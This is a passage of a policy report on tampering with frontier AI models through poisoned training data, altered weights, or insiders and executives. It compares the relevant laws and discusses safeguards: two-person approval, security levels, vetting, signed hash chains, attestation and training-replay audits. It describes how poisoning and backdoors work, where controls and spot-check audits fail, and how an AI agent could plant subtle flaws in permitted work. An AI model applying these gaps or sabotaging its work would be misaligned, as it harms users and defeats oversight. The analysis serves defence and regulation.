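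The research exemption is also in dispute. Constantin reports that some lawyers believe it places internal testing outside the Act, while Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission will have stronger grounds to ask developers how they protect a model during training if its view prevails.

Employees can now approach the regulator directly. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had warned that European whistleblower protection was inadequate and recommended a dedicated channel. The AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

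### Other rules in America, Britain and China

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline helps with tampering only if the developer has found it and it qualifies as a safety incident under the act.

At the federal level, the defence authorisation act for 2026 comes closest to addressing tampering by name. Section 1513 instructs the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI contractors that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering as well as theft. The Pentagon is to apply the framework through procurement rules, so it would bind a developer only as a condition of defence work. The developer's other customers would benefit only if it protected all its models in the same way.

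In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help guard against tampering by a chief executive if the auditor reports to the board and has access to training records. But the accord is legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment.

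Britain has no binding law for frontier models. In January 2025, its government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which lists data poisoning among the risks developers should address. The code recommends that developers record the sources of their training data, including fine-tuning data, and publish cryptographic hashes of the model files they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. It would reveal a substituted model, but not one trained on poisoned data before the developer computed the hash.

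China regulates training data more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful sources and to improve the accuracy and quality of their data. Under a 2024 technical document, human reviewers should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and a provider should reject a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. These checks are aimed at forbidden content, so a reviewer who happened to see a poisoned document might find nothing wrong with it.

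### When an insider commits a crime

American criminal law can punish an insider who tampers with a model, though it was written for other conduct. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who enter a computer without permission or exceed their access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a police database in return for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. An engineer who has permission to edit a dataset and edits it for a bad reason is in a similar position.

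The same statute gives prosecutors a better option. It also makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer "without authorization" by sending a program, information or a command. It defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who deleted his employer's files and backups before resigning. Although his job allowed him to delete files, it did not authorize him to do that damage.

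Secretly corrupting training data arguably impairs its integrity in this sense, so the clause could apply to an employee or contractor with legitimate access. It is harder to apply to a chief executive, who could claim to have authorised the change, or to an outsider who publishes misleading text and waits for the developer's software to collect it.

The Economic Espionage Act mainly targets the theft of trade secrets, but it also prohibits altering or destroying them without authorisation. A spy who altered a developer's secret weights might therefore commit economic espionage without copying anything. Prosecutors would have to prove that the spy intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out those convictions for lack of evidence. The Act's ordinary trade-secret offence does not require a link to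 a foreign government, but it does require an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, which a saboteur acting only out of anger would lack.

Both statutes punish the person who did the damage. Neither requires a developer to look for tampering or tell anyone about it.

### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers weights | Covers training data | Covers insiders | Outside check |
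|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Unreleased weights, against modification and theft | No specific duty | Yes, as "internal parties" | Developer describes its use of third parties |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Yes, through the cybersecurity duty | Only by interpretation | Not by name | Commission can evaluate the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Only for companies that sign | Yes, mainly against access and theft | Checks for signs of tampering | Yes, including executives and AI models | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
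| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems | Yes, against model poisoning | Yes, against data poisoning | Not by name | Depends on the type of system |
| UK cyber security code | No | Yes | Yes, including poisoning | Through access controls | Recommends independent testers |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | No specific duty | Lawful sources and quality | Not by name | Authorities can inspect |
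| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes, as criminal law | Yes, against damage | Yes, against damage | Yes, if the damage was unauthorised | None |

### A contractor alters the data

Suppose a contractor at a data supplier secretly changes some of a model's post-training examples, which causes the model to leave a security flaw in its code whenever it works on one particular company's software. The developer, a large American company that has signed the EU Code, releases the model in June and discovers the altered examples in September. Nobody has yet exploited a flaw.

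In California, the developer probably has nothing to report. Even if altering the data counts as an unauthorised modification of the weights, such a modification is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and neither has happened. The 24-hour rule does not require a report either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The developer would have to report the discovery only if the model had also deceived it in the way SB 53 describes.

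The developer's published statements about the model may now be wrong. It made them in good faith, but could hardly claim that if it repeated them after September. If it retrains the model into a substantially different version, it must publish a new transparency report before or at release. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If it uses this model to write its own software, and reassesses that risk after the discovery, the summary might mention the tampering.

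The developer may also have broken a promise in its safety framework, such as a promise to vet everyone who handles training data. That would violate SB 53, but the law does not require the developer to report the violation, so the attorney general would have to learn of it from someone else.

In Europe, the developer's clearest duty is to update its Model Report. Under the Code, a signatory must do this if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks no longer holds. A near miss or a sign that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate can provide such grounds. The developer must finish the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

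The duty depends on what the contractor's change does. A backdoor that made the model help with biological weapons would undermine the original assessment, because such help is one of the systemic risks every signatory must consider. A flaw aimed at one small company might not, since its effects would be too limited. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has commercial reasons to decide that the problem is small.

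An incident report is less likely at this point. The Code sets a five-day deadline when the model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office could argue that the contractor's tampering was itself a breach, but the contractor used legitimate access and the model did not cause the tampering. The answer becomes clearer if somebody exploits the flaw. The first column of this table shows how the harm might grow:

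| What happens | California | EU, for a signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds the tampering before any harm | Probably no report | Updated Model Report, if the risk assessment no longer holds |
| An intruder uses the flaw to enter the company's systems | No report, unless someone is injured or the harm is catastrophic | Initial report within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
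| The intrusion seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid | The same | Initial report within 2 days |
| Someone dies as a result | Report within 15 days, if altered data counts as modified weights | Initial report within 10 days |

The European deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and California's from when the developer discovers the incident. If the developer blamed the intrusion on an ordinary hacker, months could pass before the deadlines began to run.

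The data supplier has no duty to report under SB 53 or Article 55, since both apply to the developer, but its contract may require it to warn the developer. If a colleague of the contractor noticed the changes, SB 53 would probably not protect that colleague, because they do not work for the developer. The contractor could face prosecution for intentional damage, and possibly for economic espionage if a foreign government had paid for the work. Foreign payment would not change the developer's reporting duties, which depend on the harm and not on who caused it.

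Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the developer to warn the company whose software the contractor targeted. Unless a contract or another law requires a warning, that company might keep using the flawed code after the developer has repaired the model.

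## Preventing unauthorised changes: access, staff and security levels

A developer might stop a contractor from secretly altering training data by requiring a colleague to approve every change. Several other preventive measures also limit what one person can do alone. Such measures protect well against a single aggrieved employee or an ordinary hacker, but less well against a foreign intelligence service or a chief executive. They do almost nothing about a stranger who publishes text for the developer's software to collect.

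### Limiting who can change what

Under the principle of least privilege, people and programs get only the access that their work requires. To prevent theft, a developer mainly needs to limit who can read or copy sensitive files, while preventing tampering requires limiting who can change them. A researcher who studies the training data has to read it but rarely has to edit it, so least privilege would usually mean read-only access. A hacker who steals that researcher's password then can't use it to edit the data.

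The same principle applies to AI agents. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, coding agents have limited permissions and the company monitors their changes to code and data.

Least privilege does not stop tampering by an engineer whose job is to edit the data. To address this risk, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the release of a new model. For example, an engineer who wants to loosen a filter rule would submit the new version, and a colleague would read it and check which documents it lets through. The system would then install exactly the version that the colleague approved.

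Requiring a second person to approve changes works only if that person understands the change and takes the time to examine it. A reviewer can read a filter rule, but cannot read a billion documents or tell from a model's weights what the model will do. For weights, the reviewer can usually confirm only that the file came from the approved training run. Two employees can also conspire, so NIST suggests that organisations rotate the people who approve changes. If an AI agent writes a change and a copy of it approves the change, the review adds little, because both may have the same fault.

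Write-once storage protects data after approval, because people can read the files saved there but cannot alter or delete them. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in several places and regularly checking that they still match. These measures would stop an employee from editing a dataset just before training begins, but they would not help if the data was already poisoned when it went into storage.

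### Protecting filters and checking suppliers

The filters that remove bad data need protection too. An attacker who knows how they work can write text that gets past them, and one who can edit them can make them less accurate. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep the filters' details secret and to require several people to approve changes. They also suggest regularly adding known malicious samples to the incoming data. If a filter misses samples it should catch, somebody may have weakened it.

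One recommendation is to divide the work of filtering training data among separate teams, so that the people who detect spam, for example, do not know how their colleagues look for hidden messages. A rogue engineer would then understand only part of the system. But teams that cannot share what they know may build worse filters, and the few people who understand the whole system become more powerful. Separation could also help a dishonest executive, because each team would see only a harmless-looking part of the executive's plan.

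Data from outside suppliers passes through fewer of the developer's own controls. Banerjee and Aarne call for closer scrutiny of this data, but say researchers still need to find ways for a supplier to prove that nobody altered it before delivery. Until then, a developer can write its rules on approvals and staff checks into the supplier's contract and inspect the data before adding it to the main dataset. The developer can also keep its name from the supplier's workers, as Mercor does for its clients. A worker who wanted to sabotage a particular company would then have trouble knowing which data to alter.

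### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the most widely used scale, with five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define the levels, but it wrote them for the theft of weights and expressly excluded integrity.

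Banerjee and Aarne propose extending the top three levels to integrity:

| Level | Attackers that the developer should withstand | Resources assumed in the integrity proposal |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not covered |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not covered |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced professionals and up to $1 million |
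| SL4 | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups in standard operations | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people over several years and up to about $1 billion |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3, but RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. Her estimate was informal, but she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with developers on their security. If she was right, many developers then lacked the protections against insiders that RAND recommends.

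Some of RAND's SL3 measures would prevent tampering as well as theft. They include reducing the number of people with access to the weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, running an insider-threat programme, and comparing computers' settings with a trusted copy.

Other measures work only against theft. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so RAND's recommendations for SL4 include hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. That would slow down a thief, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments an attacker needed to get only 250 documents into the training data.

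Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write the extended levels as voluntary standards, starting with SL3 and leaving SL5 until the necessary technology matures. They prefer to cover integrity and confidentiality in one standard, so that companies do not have to reconcile competing sets of rules. Government buyers could then use the levels as a benchmark, but a company that did not sell to the government could ignore them unless a regulator made them compulsory.

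Ranking attackers by their resources also works better for break-ins than for poisoned public data. Pliny the Liberator's reported poisoning of DeepSeek's R1 took far fewer than 10 professionals and far less than $1 million. A regulator that adopted the security levels would need a separate requirement for data from open sources.

### What the SL5 standard adds

The SL5 Task Force published a first draft of its own standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It covers integrity and availability as well as theft, and counts the data that goes into a model among the assets to protect. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

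The draft would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in isolated areas called weight enclaves, where computers run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers could not type new commands and run them immediately. An engineer could alter the weights only with code that had passed testing.

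Operations on the weights would need two authorised people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. Two such people would also have to be present whenever anyone worked in the secure areas.

Data from outside would first go into a separate holding area, where software would screen it automatically. Anything the software flagged would stay there for possible human review. The developer would record which version of the software had screened which data, so that it could rescreen old data when detection improved. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is still not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

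The draft also leaves specific measures against misaligned AI models to a later version. It is meant to prepare developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so a regulator should not treat it as a description of current practice. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme with a similar aim that would protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. Nevo was the lead author of RAND's original study, which covered only theft.

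### What OpenAI and its former staff say

The Reuters investigation of OpenAI, carried by NDTV, gives the most detailed public account of access inside a leading developer. Five people familiar with the company's practices said anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository and had previously kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

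The same people said that employees had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. According to another source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

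Most of this concerns who could read information, which matters more for theft than for tampering. Three people made a more relevant complaint about internal tools. They said that employees often modified the isolated test environments researchers use to study new models, and that nobody consistently checked those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

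The former employees may not know about recent improvements, and the company has an interest in reassuring customers and investors. Neither side's published account covers who at OpenAI can edit training data or whether a second person must approve the change, so a regulator assessing the risk of tampering would have to ask.

### Watching for trouble among staff

An insider-threat programme brings together security, personnel and legal staff to look for signs that an employee may cause harm. NIST's guidance notes that some insider crimes follow months of visible discontent or conflict with colleagues. ByteDance blamed its intern's alleged sabotage on frustration over resources. Managers might have noticed that frustration and dealt with it before any damage occurred. If the signs become serious, the developer can suspend the person's access while it investigates.

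Insider-threat programmes can also do harm. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post that draws on research from other industries, warns that extreme monitoring reduces privacy, trust and wellbeing. It advises employers to treat most reports about a colleague as a reason to offer help. This advice makes sense for AI developers, because employees who expect punishment may stop reporting, and a resentful workforce is a security risk. The post also says employers probably cannot screen applicants for traits such as deceitfulness, since people can hide them in an interview.

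The SL5 draft bases monitoring and vetting on a person's access. It assigns every job to one of five levels and requires staff to be rechecked every 13 to 18 months, with the most frequent checks at the top level. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts. At the fourth they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they must accept restrictions on their next job.

Thiergart and colleagues say that private companies can't vet people as well as a government can. Using the government's system would be difficult, however. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that some clearances are open only to US citizens, and that even a lower-level "Secret" clearance typically takes several months.

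### Should nationality decide who gets access?

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that some American officials had discussed a simpler rule, which would bar foreign employees of American developers from frontier models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for all users. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

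The counter-intelligence case for treating some foreign employees differently is serious. A government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live under its control, or offer rewards that only it can provide. China's intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An American company may also be unable to check someone's history in a country whose authorities will not cooperate. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens as an unsolved problem.

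But if American developers excluded foreign staff, they would lose many of their best people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Some of those turned away would go to competitors, including Chinese ones. Thiergart said in her talk that foreign staff may be irreplaceable in critical positions. Some of them may be the reviewers a developer needs to catch tampering.

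Exclusion is also unfair to the great majority, who have done nothing wrong. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, though it makes an exception for some national security jobs.

Hiring only citizens would not make a company safe. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were American-born, held security clearances and spied for Moscow for years. Their cases also show the danger of relying too much on vetting, because both agencies vet people far more thoroughly than a private company can.

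Just Security proposes vetting people according to the harm they could do and judging them by their contacts and conduct. It cites an American arms-export rule that lets companies, in some cases, screen staff for ties to certain countries, such as regular travel or business dealings there. Most employees would need only basic checks, while those who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face a much deeper review. Nationality would still play some part, because the government normally refuses arms-export licences for Chinese nationals and developers might therefore have to keep them out of certain weapons-related tests.

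California law makes deep vetting harder. When an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone, it must describe the inquiry to that person, get written permission and let them request the report. A counter-intelligence specialist told the Senate that companies could not properly investigate foreign influence if they had to show candidates the results. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the investigation but make it harder for a wrongly accused employee to respond.

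Individual vetting is a better safeguard against tampering than rules based on nationality. Close ties to a foreign intelligence service are a reason to keep someone away from training data whatever their nationality, and nationality alone is weak evidence of such ties. Export rules also address a different danger because they restrict what people can learn, so a developer could obey them fully and still let a disgruntled citizen edit the training data alone.

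### Controls that an executive cannot override

Vetting offers little protection against a chief executive, who has usually passed every check and can order staff to make exceptions. One safeguard is software that accepts new weights only when two people each use their part of a key. A chief executive who holds neither part cannot simply order the change and has to persuade both keyholders.

Those people may be afraid to refuse their employer. The protection is stronger if at least one of them answers to the board and cannot be dismissed by the executive. A developer may also need an emergency override, for example to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. It could set the system to notify the board whenever someone uses the override.

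A determined executive could still replace the staff, have engineers build a second system without the controls, or choose two loyal people to approve the change. If the executive also controls the board, reporting to it achieves little. The SL5 draft has a related weakness in that it lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that its facilities meet the standard, and leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance. Someone outside the company would have to check that the controls still work as described.

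Even so, these controls make secrecy harder, because the executive has to involve several people. AI agents that obey the executive would remove that check, so a rule on two-person approval should require both approvers to be human.

### The cost in speed

Developers have a commercial reason to resist these measures. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Thiergart believes that strict separation of information, as in government programmes, would reduce developers' productivity too much. The SL5 draft acknowledges that its rules might prevent developers from training one model across several distant sites. A later study by RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

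A company releases a new model or approves a final dataset fairly rarely, so requiring a second person's approval at those points should cause little delay. Requiring it for every experiment would slow research far more. The SL5 draft similarly allows researchers and AI models to run unreviewed code in confined areas away from the weights. A regulator could start by requiring two-person approval and write-once storage for whatever goes into a released model, and require isolated networks only for models that a state would treat as a top-priority target.

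Developers also have to weigh delay against the cost of an attack. Banerjee and Aarne note that a developer may have to restart training if it cannot remove a poisoned behaviour, which they describe as financially catastrophic. But the developer pays for security every day and may never suffer an attack, and customers would bear much of the harm if one happened. Companies are therefore unlikely to choose enough protection on their own.

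### Which attackers remain

There is little public evidence of how well these measures prevent tampering at real frontier developers. The following judgements rest mainly on how the measures work:

| Attacker | What the measures should mostly stop | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved employee | Changes made alone or after approval | A harmful change that looks reasonable to a reviewer |
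| Recruited employee | The same | A well-disguised change, or a second recruit who approves it |
| Criminal or amateur hacker | Changes made through one stolen account | An attack on the approval system itself |
| Foreign intelligence service | Cheap and hurried operations | A patient operation that combines hackers, recruits and suppliers |
| Executive | A secret order to one engineer | A change made with loyal staff, or after weakening the rules |
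| AI agent | Changes outside its permissions | Subtle flaws in work that it is allowed to do |
| Outsider who publishes text | Very little | Any poisoned text that the filters miss |

Of the possible attackers, an aggrieved employee is the one a developer can do most to stop at a reasonable cost. A foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop, but having to recruit two people instead of one increases the risk that somebody will report the approach. Guarding against stolen passwords and bribed engineers does not hinder an outsider, who gains nothing from either.

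## Records that show how a model was trained

Access controls make tampering less likely, but a regulator cannot tell from them whether anyone tampered with a particular model. Developers can already use signed records to prove that a model file is the one they tested and approved. It is much harder to prove that the file came from the declared data and training procedure, and researchers have made every step of pre-training checkable only for a model far smaller than a frontier one. Even with both proofs, the training data itself could still have been tampered with.

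### Hashes and signatures

These records rely on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code and always gives the same code for the same file. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code, so two people who each hold a copy of a model can check that the copies match by comparing the codes.

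A digital signature can show who made a file, which a hash alone cannot. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature identifies only the key, so anyone who steals an engineer's key can sign as that engineer. A signature also doesn't show that the signer examined the file or described it truthfully.

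For a dataset of billions of documents, a developer can compute a code called a hash for each document, then hash those codes in pairs, and repeat until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any document changes the root. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. With a tree over the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pre-training mixture, the Allen Institute could prove that one document belonged to the dataset by showing that document and about 32 hashes, without revealing the other documents.

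### The chain from data to deployment

A developer that wants to show where a released model came from could build the record in six steps:

1. When data arrives, the developer hashes it and records its source and date. For artificial data, it also records which model wrote each example.
2. Whenever software filters or changes the data, the developer logs the hash of what went in, the version of the software and the hash of what came out. The engineer responsible signs the entry.
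3. Before training starts, the developer signs the hashes of the final dataset, the training code and the settings.
4. During training, the developer hashes and signs each saved checkpoint, and includes the hash of the previous one.
5. The people who approve the release sign the hash of the exact checkpoint that the testers examined.
6. Each server that runs the model computes the hash of the weights it has loaded and compares it with the approved hash.

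Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of these measures and consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence against swapping the real model for a poisoned one. Such a swap would fail at step 6. If an engineer quietly changed the dataset after step 3, the dataset's hash would no longer match the signed one.

The chain also has to cover every legitimate change. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash, so the compression needs its own signed entry. The hash does not cover the instructions that a model receives, so it would not have revealed the changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025.

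The log itself needs protection. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who edits an old entry breaks the link to the next. An administrator who controls the whole log could still rewrite everything from that point on consistently. To make such a rewrite detectable, the developer can regularly send the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as an auditor. The 64-character hash reveals nothing about the data, but the auditor can later use it to prove that somebody rewrote the log. This is especially useful against an executive, who may be able to give orders to everyone who keeps the records. It does not help if an entry was false when first written.

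Standards exist for part of this chain. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, and it can record the signature in a public log. A customer who downloads the model can then check that it is complete and came from the expected publisher, but the signature does not show how the publisher trained the model.

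### Hardware attestation

The comparison in step 6 works only if the server reports the hash of the weights it is running. An attacker who controls the server could make it report the approved hash while it runs different weights.

Hardware attestation is meant to let someone elsewhere check whether a machine is running approved software. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs a report of the result. The person checking can then verify the signature against the manufacturer's records. If the loaded software hashes the model's weights before using them, the report can cover the model too.

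Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, write that using the protected mode of chips such as NVIDIA's H100 slows training, and that customers lose all their guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. He therefore proposes that inspectors also examine a sample of chips for physical damage. Attestation would be good evidence when the suspected saboteur is a remote hacker or an engineer without access to the data centre, and weaker evidence when it is the company or state that owns the building.

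### Why training itself is harder to verify

A dishonest engineer could sign one dataset at step 3, train the model on another, and sign the resulting checkpoints at step 4. Every hash and signature would still pass verification, because none of them proves that the signed dataset produced the checkpoints.

A developer can check that a finished model has not been altered by comparing its weights with a reference hash. This does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and nobody knows what the next hash should be without carrying out the step.

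Shavit gives several reasons why it is unworkable for an auditor to repeat the whole run. It would take as much computing as the original, and the developer would probably refuse to hand over its data and weights. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic would make even two honest runs gradually diverge. A dishonest developer might also invent a history that leads to the same weights, for example by claiming that the finished weights were the random numbers with which training began.

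Shavit instead proposes checking samples of the run. The developer keeps a transcript of the data in the order the model saw it, the settings and a series of checkpoints. An auditor picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one on the declared data, and checks that the result is close to the later one. The developer also commits to the data and settings before training by recording their hash, which makes a false history harder to invent. The idea of re-running segments comes from earlier research on proving who owns a model.

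Shavit designed the scheme to let governments check whether companies or other states were breaking agreed rules on large training runs. In his full design, chips would also save copies of the weights at random moments, and inspectors would match these with the transcripts. The same spot checks could expose an insider who trained a model on undeclared data. However, Shavit reports no experiments and does not solve the problem of making the check provably secure.

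*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested a check that needs less computation. The paper found that a language model does unusually well on text it was just trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If a developer says that a model was trained on certain documents just before a checkpoint, the model saved at that checkpoint should do unusually well on them. The auditor needs to test only about 1 per cent of the data, and the check takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used for the original training.

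The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights and also examined public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion. The test exposed false histories in which a developer had joined two runs, invented checkpoints or trained without some of the declared data. It could not expose secretly added data, because the auditor does not know which documents to check. Re-running the affected segment of training revealed even fairly small additions.

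### How many segments must an auditor re-run?

Suppose a developer logs its training run as 10,000 equal segments, and someone secretly trained on different data in 10 of them. An auditor re-runs 500 segments chosen at random. Each altered segment has a 95 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 10 are left out is about 0.95^10, or 60 per cent. The auditor therefore has only about a 40 per cent chance of re-running at least one altered segment.

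If an auditor re-runs a share *f* of the segments in a training run and *k* segments have been altered, the chance of re-running at least one altered segment is roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 10 altered segments, the auditor has to re-run about a quarter of all segments for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

| Altered segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 500 random re-runs meet one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
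|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 40% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | More than 99% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 30 |

The calculation assumes that re-running an altered segment always exposes the alteration. The developer must also hand over its hashes before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise, the developer could prepare a false record for the chosen segments.

Spot checks can catch widespread changes but are likely to miss changes concentrated in a few segments. If Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents were spread evenly over 10,000 segments, each would contain about 387,000. A single segment could hold the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, and re-running 500 segments chosen at random would have a 5 per cent chance of including it. The effect of poisoning an early segment might fade as training continued, as the language switch did in their experiments,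 but an insider could poison a late segment instead.

Auditors can improve their odds of detecting undeclared data by looking for training segments in which the weights changed by an unusual amount between checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found such a change when they added undeclared program code equal to 5 per cent of one segment's data. They concede that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

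### Why two honest runs differ

A re-run may not always expose an alteration if honest runs also produce different results. Computers store most numbers approximately and round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format common in AI. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, the answer is 1. If it adds the last two first, the answer is 0, because it rounds −65,503 to −65,504.

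AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip add them in different orders. Badash and colleagues found a short calculation that gives 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a training run, such differences build up and produce different weights, even with the same data and software.

An auditor can respond by accepting any result that is close enough. *OVIG* (2026) does this, with a tolerance based on the variation observed between honest runs. But Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider might hide a harmful change within such a tolerance. If re-running exposes an altered segment only half the time, the auditor's chance of catching at least one of the 10 altered segments in the example falls from 40 per cent to about 22 per cent.

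### Progress towards exact replay

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable, so that the hashes match if and only if the calculations do. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues did this across three types of NVIDIA chip. Their system calculated with extra precision, rounded the results and recorded how it had rounded in doubtful cases, so that the auditor's chip could round the same way. They repeated the training of an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

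*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes software that forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. With this software, training a model of about 1 billion weights on one chip took around 60 per cent longer. The paper also describes how to settle a dispute between two parties who ran the same training and got different results. The parties compare hashes to find the first step where they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee only has to repeat that operation to see who was wrong.

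A full pre-training run followed in September 2026. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They released all the pre-training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and the hash of every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result, bit for bit. No single auditor could repeat the whole run this way, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people each check a few steps.

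Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which develops technology for training models on other people's computers and so has a commercial interest in this kind of verification. Several of them also worked on *Verde*. Outsiders can, however, test Gensyn's claim with the released files. The run was about five times slower than well-optimised training on the same six machines, a much larger slowdown than the 60 per cent measured earlier on one chip.

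Badash and colleagues want to avoid this penalty by letting the developer train normally and making the auditor's computer imitate the developer's chips. Their software exactly reproduced the results of large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training, from three generations of NVIDIA chips. They have shown this only for individual multiplications, while a training run combines an enormous number of them with other operations.

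| Work | What it demonstrated | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A design for spot checks | No experiment |
| Choi and colleagues | Approximate checks of the declared data | 1 billion weights |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Exact repetition on different chips | 117 million weights |
| Arun and colleagues | Repeatable training and a way to settle disputes | About 1 billion weights |
| Badash and colleagues | Exact imitation of a chip's arithmetic | Single matrix multiplications |
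| Donaghy and colleagues | A complete pre-training run that others can replay | 1.61 billion weights |

A mathematical proof that the developer trained the model correctly would remove the need to re-run anything. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work it covers. Proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes for a network with 125 million weights.

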